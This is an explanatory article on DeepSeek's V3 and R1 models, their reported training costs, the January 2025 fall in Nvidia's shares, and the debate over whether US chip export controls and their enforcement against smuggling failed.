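# Binoy Kampmark on DeepSeek and the 2025 shock to US AI dominance

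## Kampmark's columns and the release of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, eastern China. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text of their own). Both scored close to the best American models, and the company said they had cost very little to train. A week after the second release, investors sold shares in Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips, and its market value fell by a record amount. Soon afterwards, US officials and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accused DeepSeek of copying. Much of the commentary came from writers on diplomacy and power, such as the Australian academic and columnist Binoy Kampmark.

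Kampmark is a senior lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne and a former Commonwealth scholar at Selwyn College, Cambridge, according to The Daily Star's *Binoy Kampmark* page. His profile at Modern Ghana, one of many sites that carry his columns, describes his research as combining law, international relations and history. Scoop's *Binoy Kampmark* archive has 19 columns from the five weeks to 20 September 2025, mostly on war, diplomacy and politics. Only one concerns AI, and it is mainly about government, mocking Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, for appointing an "AI minister".

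Kampmark's background does not include training in machine learning. He depends on the same company papers and press reports as everyone else for what a model cost or which chips it ran on, so his claims about these add no evidence. He is better qualified to write about how governments talk about their rivals and the laws and sanctions they use against them.

Searches by name found no column by Kampmark on DeepSeek. One may exist, because the searches did not cover the lists of his columns for January and February 2025, when it would most likely have appeared. The arguments that follow are those of the writers named with them, not Kampmark's.

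In an early review of the commentary on DeepSeek, *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, the London defence think tank RUSI identified two common claims: that DeepSeek showed the US had taken the wrong approach to AI, and that it showed US restrictions on chip sales had failed. The most alarmed commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, with China leapfrogging the US. On the Australian left, Green Left's *DeepSeek exposes the soft underbelly of Trump’s tech broligarchy* (2025) described a "perceived" American lead that was dwindling. *DeepSeek*, from the National University of Singapore, focused on smaller countries, which might use open AI models to avoid choosing between the two powers. It framed that choice in terms of techno-nationalism, which treats a country's technology as an instrument of national power, to be promoted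 at home and denied to rivals.

### A hedge fund's side project

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his data-driven hedge fund. The fund had access to a cache of powerful Nvidia processors, according to Digital Journal's *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026). Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told Congress in written testimony that the way DeepSeek builds models reflects High-Flyer's machine-learning research and its practice of getting more out of its computers.

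IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, says DeepSeek already had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips when the US restrictions began in October 2022. NUS identifies about 10,000 of them as A100s, then a leading chip for AI work. The chips must have belonged to High-Flyer, because DeepSeek did not exist yet.

Those restrictions are US export controls, revised often since 2022, that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes their purpose as preserving an American lead that rested partly on enormous computing budgets. The first version covered chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on its H100 and legally sold the result in China as the H800 until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023.

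### V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose model that answers straight away. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This design is called a mixture of experts. In most layers, a small routing component sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised blocks, and one additional block handles every token. The amount of computation depends mainly on the active parameters, so V3 has the capacity of a very large model but needs computation closer to that of a much smaller one. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, half the usual width, which saves time and memory if the engineers can control rounding errors.

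The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 scored higher on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems (90.2% to 74.6%), and slightly higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (88.5% to 87.2%). It scored lower on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts (24.9% to 38.2%).

DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025, "with little fanfare" (Sun and Zhang, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown with its o1 model in September 2024 that this raised scores sharply, but had published little about the method. DeepSeek published its own, surprisingly simple method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

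It starts from V3 and a stock of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a batch of attempts at each problem. Each attempt earns a reward, chiefly for a correct final answer, and training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. "Better" here means better than the rest of the batch. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its weight in the update is

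*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the batch) / (standard deviation of the batch).

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model learns nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong. The method is attractive because it judges each attempt against the others in its batch, whereas older methods trained a second large model to estimate how well each attempt should do.

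DeepSeek first used this process to train R1-Zero, without any worked examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its writing was untidy and it switched between languages mid-solution. DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable worked solutions and later added a round of training on about 800,000 selected examples.

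These were R1's main results beside those of o1, as DeepSeek reported them in January 2025:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | Broad multiple-choice knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
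| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 were about level in mathematics and coding, but R1 was behind on science questions and well behind on factual recall. R1's lead on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics test, was a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek also took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching the model from mainland China, so the scores do not come from one laboratory testing both models under the same conditions. Still, Charles Mok's verdict in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that R1 was on par with o1 and V3 with GPT-4o is a fair summary of most of these numbers.

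By 2026, the programmer Simon Willison's running log, *34 posts tagged “deepseek”*, had reached DeepSeek's V4 family. In October of that year, Wright (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* that DeepSeek had released DeepInfer, an open-source tool for running models.

V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Many accounts, including the Lowy Institute's *DeepSeek diplomacy* (2025), call them open-source, but DeepSeek did not release the training data needed to rebuild them from scratch. Most people encountered DeepSeek through its free chatbot rather than by downloading the weights, and the Lowy Institute notes that the chatbot went to the top of Apple's App Store chart.

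DeepSeek also released six smaller models with R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to pass on some of its abilities. In the version at the centre of the later dispute, someone queries a stronger model millions of times and uses the replies to teach a smaller one to mimic it (Daily Maverick, 2026). This requires access to the stronger model's answers but not its parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, scored 47.0% on the AIME after trial-and-error training of the kind used for R1-Zero. It scored 72.6% when DeepSeek used distillation instead, training it on R1's written solutions.

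### What the $5.576 million covers

The number that travelled furthest comes from a short table in the V3 report. It counts effort in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being a single AI chip running for an hour, and it divides the work into three stages. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2,664,000 GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

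2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000.

The number of hours looks plausible. DeepSeek said it used a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Divided among those chips, 2,788,000 hours is about 57 days, which fits the company's statement that the main run took less than two months.

The $5.6 million figure is only a notional rent for the chips used in the successful training run, so a company starting from scratch could not repeat DeepSeek's work for that amount. The report says that the sum excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design and data. Such work can easily use more computing than the final run. The figure also leaves out staff and the purchase of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, eleven times as much, before any spending on a building or a power supply.

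The figure also excludes the reasoning training that produced R1, the model that caused the alarm. DeepSeek disclosed that cost only in September 2025, in material published with a version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. The additional training took about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Adding the cost of V3, on which R1 is built, brings the total to about $5.87 million, which still covers only successful runs.

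Early coverage often missed these distinctions. Sun and Zhang wrote that R1 was "reportedly developed at only a fraction of the cost" of GPT-4o, and the University of Sydney's *DeepSeek* (2025) credited the company with matching its rivals on "a fraction of the cash and computing power". DeepSeek made neither claim in its V3 report, which gave the cost of only one training run. The difference in what customers paid was real and easy to check. At launch, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, and OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1.

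## What the fall in Nvidia's shares showed about US dominance

R1 had been free to download for a week when US markets opened on Monday 27 January 2025. By the close, Nvidia's shares had fallen 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42, cutting the company's value by $589 billion, according to Chatham House's *Will China’s DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?* (2025). No company had ever lost so much in a day; the previous record was Nvidia's own loss of $279 billion in September 2024. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 3.1%, and Meyer (2025) put the loss across US stocks at over $1 trillion.

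The dollar loss was so big in large part because Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion. Its shares fell by a larger percentage on one day in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The day after the DeepSeek fall, they rose almost 9%, recovering about $260 billion, and by 20 February they were within 2% of their price before the fall. They dropped below $100 in early April, when President Trump's tariffs hit the whole market, and returned to their pre-DeepSeek price in June. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

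Many commentators saw the January fall as significant for the United States as well as for Nvidia. The economist and former Greek finance minister Varoufakis (2025), in *Cloud Capital vs AI*, wrote the next day that DeepSeek had changed the global AI landscape in a week. An explainer on the University of Salford's website sets out the reasoning behind such claims most clearly. Before R1, investors could assume that the most advanced models needed huge data centres, so Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would face few competitors. DeepSeek then came close to matching those companies' models, apparently for far less money. If competing took so little money, the American lead was fragile, and so were share prices that depended on it lasting.

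### Did DeepSeek cause the fall?

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee doubted that DeepSeek's R1 model caused the fall. He pointed out that R1 had already been out for a week and that it ran on Nvidia chips. Professional investors are supposed to react to public information within minutes, and a popular new product that runs on a company's chips is an odd reason to sell that company's shares.

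Other price changes on the same day suggest that DeepSeek did set off the selling:

| Company | Main business | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity generation | −28% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity generation | −21% |
| Broadcom | Chips, including AI chips | −17% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% |
| Alphabet | Search and advertising (Google) | −4% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −2% |
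| Meta | Social networks | +2% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3% |

Investors had bid up the two power companies in 2024 because they expected data centres to need a lot of electricity. A fear that AI would need fewer data centres explains why power companies and chip designers fell together while Apple rose, and it is hard to think of another cause that would. DeepSeek's obscurity helps explain the delay. The Free Press' *DeepSeek Is a Wake-Up Call* described it as a start-up "almost no one had heard of until last week", and DeepSeek's app climbed the download charts just before the sell-off. Lee's point about timing does show that investors were reacting to publicity, since specialists had known for days any technical facts that investors learned that Monday.

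The same table is evidence against the larger claim about American decline. If investors had concluded that US companies were losing their technological lead, they should have sold the companies that build AI models, but they mostly sold the suppliers. Alphabet and Microsoft fell only a little, and Meta, which also builds models, rose. In The Strategist's *Will DeepSeek upend US tech dominance?*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued that it was a mistake to focus on two rival countries, and that DeepSeek was better understood as a start-up taking on established firms. Varoufakis distinguished "cloud capital", roughly the platforms through which large technology companies reach and steer their customers, from AI services, which he thought had always been a bubble. His distinction fits Meta's rise better than the idea of a lost national lead does.

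### Spending as a barrier

RUSI's *DeepSeek's Disruption* attributed the American lead in AI to excellent research, corporate investment and superior chips. DeepSeek's models gave reason to doubt the importance of investment, but much less reason to doubt the importance of chips, because DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's. DeepSeek also had resources to draw on, since its parent hedge fund had bought thousands of processors.

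The claim that DeepSeek caught up for far less money is true only in a limited sense. The Free Press gave the $6 million figure for R1, but it was for V3. More importantly, DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had previewed o1 four months before R1 appeared. DeepSeek's engineers therefore already knew that training a model to reason in steps would work, and didn't have to search for an approach that did.

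Later developers also benefit from general improvements in method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who starts a year later needs about a third as much computing. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, but anyone following the trend should have expected some of DeepSeek's saving.

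So R1 is good evidence that a lead in AI models lasts months rather than years, but not that holding the lead is cheap. The leading company has to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones. A short lead may even require more spending, because the company has to keep producing something new to stay ahead.

Prices were a more immediate problem for American companies. OpenAI had charged $60 for a million tokens of o1's output. o1's successor, o3, cost $40 when it went on general sale in April 2025, and OpenAI cut that to $8 in June. Competition can make it hard for even the company with the best model to charge much for it. DeepSeek was not the only source of that competition, since Google and other American companies were competing on price too.

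### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

The sell-off made sense only if cheaper AI would lead companies to buy fewer chips. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, questioned that assumption the same day, and the University of Sydney's *Why DeepSeek’s AI leap only puts China in front for now* (2025) said the market had missed several ways in which DeepSeek's advances could increase demand for hardware. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

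The paradox depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. Suppose each answer from a model takes an amount of computing *c*, that the price of an answer moves in line with *c*, and that people ask for *Q* answers. Total computing is *c* × *Q*. If *Q* varies as *c*^(−*ε*), where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, then

total computing varies as *c*^(1−*ε*).

If *c* falls tenfold and *ε* = 0.5, people ask for about three times as many answers and total computing falls by about two-thirds. With *ε* = 1.5, they ask for about 32 times as many and total computing roughly triples. Whether total computing rises or falls depends on whether *ε* is above or below 1, which nobody knew in January 2025. R1 also often writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so a company that switches to it from an ordinary model may need more computing per question even if each token takes little computing.

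Nvidia's sales rose, as the optimists expected. Its revenue grew 45%, from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended that October, so the feared collapse in demand did not happen. The growth does not establish that *ε* is above 1, because Nvidia's customers had planned much of that spending before they heard of DeepSeek, and they were also buying chips to train larger models.

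Trump had announced the Stargate project on 21 January, six days before the sell-off, with OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle among the partners. Futurism reported that they meant to commit $100 billion to data centres at first and $500 billion over four years. Kyeyune (2025) called Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley a colossal bet and saw DeepSeek as a threat to this sort of infrastructure. Futurism noted that Nvidia had lost more than Stargate's budget in a matter of hours. The comparison is a little misleading, because Stargate's $500 billion was money that companies intended to spend, whereas Nvidia's $589 billion was a fall in the market value of its shares, and no data centre lost funding because of it. By September 2025 the partners had announced sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years.

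RUSI had proposed a test in its early review. If investors kept backing the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental work), DeepSeek's releases would not be a turning point. If they began to doubt the value of ever larger models, money would move towards cheaper models and fitting them into ordinary businesses. Investors did keep backing the largest projects. In early 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $320 billion or so that year, and they spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). But many of the businesses that buy AI turned to cheaper models at the same time, a combination RUSI's test did not allow for.

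### Models, computing power and use

Liu and Widder (2026) complain in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. One of them is surely what there is to win. A country might be called dominant in AI because its companies have the best models, the most computing power, or the most people and businesses using their products. In January 2025 commentators tended to treat these measures as one, but they have since diverged.

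American companies still have the best models. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available ones are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind, roughly as R1 was behind o1. DeepSeek has kept releasing models but has not overtaken the American leaders.

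The American advantage in computing power is far larger. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four would spend $740 billion at the top of those ranges, 80% more than in 2025. DeepSeek has 20,000 GPUs, according to a leaked recording of Liang Wenfeng talking to new shareholders, cited in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost $600 million, about what Amazon plans to spend every day, though some of Amazon's money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

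The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that spending on this scale had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. The worry that such investments might never pay off was reasonable in January 2025 and still is, but DeepSeek's success neither confirmed nor dispelled it.

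American companies have most to worry about in how widely their models are used, though they are well ahead with the general public. AI Central's *Why China Will Win the AI Wars* cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower of 910 million downloads for ChatGPT and 125 million for DeepSeek's app, which count against the prediction in its title. But app downloads leave out most business use of an open-weight model, because a company can run the model on its own machines or rent it from a cloud provider. Saudi Aramco had installed DeepSeek in its main data centre, and HSBC and Standard Chartered were testing it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered it to their cloud customers, so an American company can earn money from a Chinese model's popularity.

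By 2026 cost was drawing American firms to DeepSeek as well. Hale (2026), in *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek*, attributed the shift to the cost of American AI. The consulting company Accenture had reportedly told senior staff to use AI or give up hope of promotion, but it later ordered many employees to keep their spending on Anthropic's Claude to $29 a month, according to a 404 Media report that Wright cites. Wright expected DeepSeek's DeepInfer tool to attract more American businesses because it addresses the ongoing cost of using a model.

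The Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models on 20 November 2026. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. DeepSeek is not the only Chinese developer to benefit. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

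How much power this gives China is less clear. Nandi and Balasubramani (2025), in *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, argue that DeepSeek's rise is reinforcing new forms of dependency. But a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them without paying the developer, whatever the developer or the Chinese government decides. It depends on China mainly for the next version. Running the model on an American server doesn't remove the security risk, because the model itself could have hidden flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI also face a commercial threat, because customers who find a free model good enough have no reason to pay for the best one.

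## Whether DeepSeek showed that export controls had failed

DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had deliberately slowed to comply with US export controls. Within days of R1's release, many writers concluded that the controls had failed, though they meant different things by this. CSIS wrote that R1 had appeared "contrary to what export controls promised", in effect saying that the controls had not stopped China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the rules might be speeding China up by pushing Chinese engineers to use scarce computing more efficiently. Dean Ball, a research fellow quoted in Asia Times, said that a government can keep computing resources away from China but cannot export-control ideas, which implies that such controls cannot work at all if ideas matter most.

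One good Chinese model is enough to show that the export controls did not stop China. Showing that they backfired requires a comparison with what Chinese companies would have done without them, and showing that they cannot work requires evidence that even well-designed and well-enforced controls would fail.

All these writers make roughly the same argument. Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI, DeepSeek had only restricted chips, and it still came close to the best American models, so the controls failed. The third premise is sound, since Allen judged DeepSeek's January 2025 models comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, but the first two need more care.

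### The chips that the rules allowed

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the Biden administration's national security adviser, said the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The administration did not promise to stop Chinese AI altogether. But government sources told Allen that they had assumed the October 2022 rules would leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design anything better for China.

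Nvidia could modify its existing chips instead of designing new ones, because they contain spare circuitry and fuses for switching off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips without reducing their processing power, then sold them in China as A800s. The H800 likewise kept nearly all of the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

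Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022. It did not close the gap until October 2023, and in the intervening year Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion. Calling DeepSeek's chips "restricted hardware" is therefore misleading. The H800 was among the best AI chips in the world for most purposes, and any Chinese company could legally buy it.

IFP, a Washington think tank, argues in *The H20 Problem* that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke a separate rule against using American chips in supercomputers above a certain size.

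DeepSeek also started with far more computing power than most Chinese companies. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100s, and only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, owned as many. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued, against the sceptics, that Washington needed smarter controls, not fewer, because DeepSeek had exploited gaps in the rules and slow updates that gave Chinese firms time to stockpile. On this evidence, the first version of the controls failed by its designers' own standard, but that shows only that one rule was badly drawn.

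### The claim of 50,000 H100s

The second premise is weaker still if DeepSeek secretly had better chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not discuss them because of the export controls (The Hill, *DeepSeek's rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI*, 2025). Nvidia has never been able to sell the H100 legally in China, so this was in effect an accusation of smuggling, for which Wang offered no proof.

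Days later SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, cited anonymous industry sources for a similar total of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes several products. According to Allen's summary, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, plus 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after October 2023. If SemiAnalysis was correct, Wang's total was about right, but four-fifths of the chips were models that Nvidia could legally sell in China when those models came out.

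Wang's figure remains an allegation. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, and Nvidia replied that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. In 2026 Liang reportedly mentioned 20,000 GPUs to shareholders. That is well short of 50,000, but SemiAnalysis had also counted the hedge fund's chips.

The evidence about V3 itself is better. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with slow links, which the company would have had little reason to work on if it had trained the model on H100s. DeepSeek therefore probably trained V3 on H800s, as it said. This does not rule out its use of H100s for other work, such as experiments before the final run.

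### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

The claim that the controls backfired depends on why DeepSeek became so efficient. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, described its efficiency as a likely result of the controls. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University made the same point to GZERO Media, saying that necessity is the mother of invention. V3's engineering provides a way to check this explanation.

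The largest saving came from activating only part of the model for each token. A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

computation ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model of July 2024, used all of its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 11.5 times as much. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times DeepSeek's total.

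So the mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip time between the two companies. That design did not come from a shortage of chips. Google researchers published a language model of this kind in 2017 and the French company Mistral released one in 2023, and neither had to work around US export controls.

DeepSeek's work on communication is a better candidate. V3's specialised blocks do not fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread those of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. The eight that a token needs might sit in eight different servers, and its data has to travel to them and back at every such layer. Computers can sit idle while they wait for data, as the University of Sydney explained. DeepSeek reduced the waiting in two steps:

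- It allowed each token to visit at most four servers. The data crosses the network between servers once for each of them, and the chips inside a server then pass it along over their own faster links.
- It overlapped the work. While the data for one batch of text is in transit, the chips do the arithmetic for another.

Doing arithmetic and communication one after the other takes the sum of their times, whereas overlapping them perfectly takes only the longer of the two. DeepSeek said that the two times were roughly equal for V3, so overlapping them could nearly halve the training time. This required reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, told ChinaTalk in *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next* that the engineers had gone a layer below CUDA, Nvidia's usual programming system, to control parts of the chip directly.

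Some of this was clearly a response to the H800. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several chips share the arithmetic within a layer and constantly exchange results, because the chip's slowed links made it inefficient. But Nvidia had slowed only the links inside a server and left the network between servers at its normal speed, so the four-server limit addressed a bottleneck that American laboratories also have.

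The skills also predated the shortage. Xu said High-Flyer had probably run its own data centre since 2019. So scarcity probably explains some of DeepSeek's choices, but not most of its saving compared with Meta.

The same figures suggest that the 2022 rule did little to hold DeepSeek back, because good engineers could work around its limit on link speed. Dividing operations by hours shows that DeepSeek got about as much useful arithmetic from an hour on an H800 as Meta did from an hour on an H100, partly because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers.

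Even if scarcity had caused all of DeepSeek's efficiency, the controls would not necessarily have backfired. If a laboratory's capability depends on its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them, controls that halve its chips help it only if they also make it more than twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been. DeepSeek also published its methods, and US companies were soon adapting them for use on far more chips. Sheehan and Winter-Levy note that Liang named access to computing power as DeepSeek's main obstacle.

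A more serious argument that export controls have backfired is that denying Chinese companies Nvidia's chips gives them a reason to buy from Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures them. Allen reported that SMIC expected to be able to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 on its 7-nanometre lines, enough for millions of Ascend chips a year if it made nothing else. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was aiming for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028.

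It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, more than a year before the controls on chipmaking equipment that Allen discusses. In any case, DeepSeek does not support the claim, because it trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's hardware.

### The delay argument and the rules since 2023

Defenders of the controls replied that critics had judged them too early. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* pointed out that the controls took full effect only in October 2023. Chips remain useful for years, so a ban on new sales has little effect until American companies replace theirs with better ones. Sam Winter-Levy, in the interview with Sheehan, thought a gap might reopen as US companies installed Nvidia's newest chips.

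This was a good answer in January 2025, but it can't be accepted indefinitely, or no Chinese success could ever count as evidence against the controls. More than three years have passed since October 2023, and Chinese models are still only months behind, so the gap has not visibly reopened, at least among released models.

That would be a serious blow to the delay argument if the US had kept its rules steady. It changed them repeatedly:

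| Date | Change in US policy | Best Nvidia AI chip open to Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips with both high computing power and fast links | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits on computing power whatever the link speed | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | None comparable |
| July 2025 | Promise to license the H20 again | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200, with a licence |

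The H20 shows why it is difficult to decide which chips to restrict. It has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, which makes it poor for training, but its memory is faster. A model has to fetch its active parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write. This makes the H20 well suited to reasoning models, which produce long outputs. RAND called restricting it vital for this reason, and IFP warned that Nvidia was about to export more than 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion, to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

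The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were urging companies not to buy it, so China's chip shortage was partly Beijing's own choice.

The H200 was a much bigger concession. It has the H100's computing power and more memory, so the licences allowed Chinese companies to buy a better chip than the ones Wang had accused DeepSeek of hiding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found mixed signals, with Congress taking more interest in restricting remote access as the administration reopened sales. Remote access lets a Chinese company rent advanced chips in another country without importing any. In December 2026 Congress was still considering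 further controls.

The rules have changed too often for the record since 2023 to show that export controls are bound to fail. Ball was right that ideas spread, and DeepSeek's own papers helped to spread them. But a company that knows how to build a good model still needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. Winter-Levy distinguished the computing needed to train one impressive model from the much larger amount needed to supply billions of people. DeepSeek cast doubt on the hope that controls could prevent Chinese companies from training such a model, but it did little to test whether controls limit how many people those companies can supply. In his CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Allen wrote that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. Distillation makes even that harder, because it offers a way around a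 shortage of chips.

### Smuggling

Smuggling also makes the effect of the export controls harder to judge. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese buyers could still get H800s legally. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completing H100 deals worth more than $100 million. These deals total at least $800 million, or roughly 27,000 chips at $30,000 each. When warned of an inspection, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines and showed those to the inspectors. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the report.

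Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more forthcoming about smuggling in general when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

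Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

Huang's admission strengthens the case that Washington has enforced its rules badly, but weakens the case that the rules backfired, because a company that trains on smuggled chips has not shown what it can do without them. How much the admission matters depends on how many chips were smuggled, which McGuire (2026) lists as an open question in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* If smugglers moved only a few tens of thousands, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American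 leaders mostly by using chips they could legally buy or rent, which would be hard for defenders of the controls to explain. If smugglers moved hundreds of thousands, nobody has yet seen how those laboratories would perform under a real shortage.

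## The charge of copying and the rivalry between the US and China

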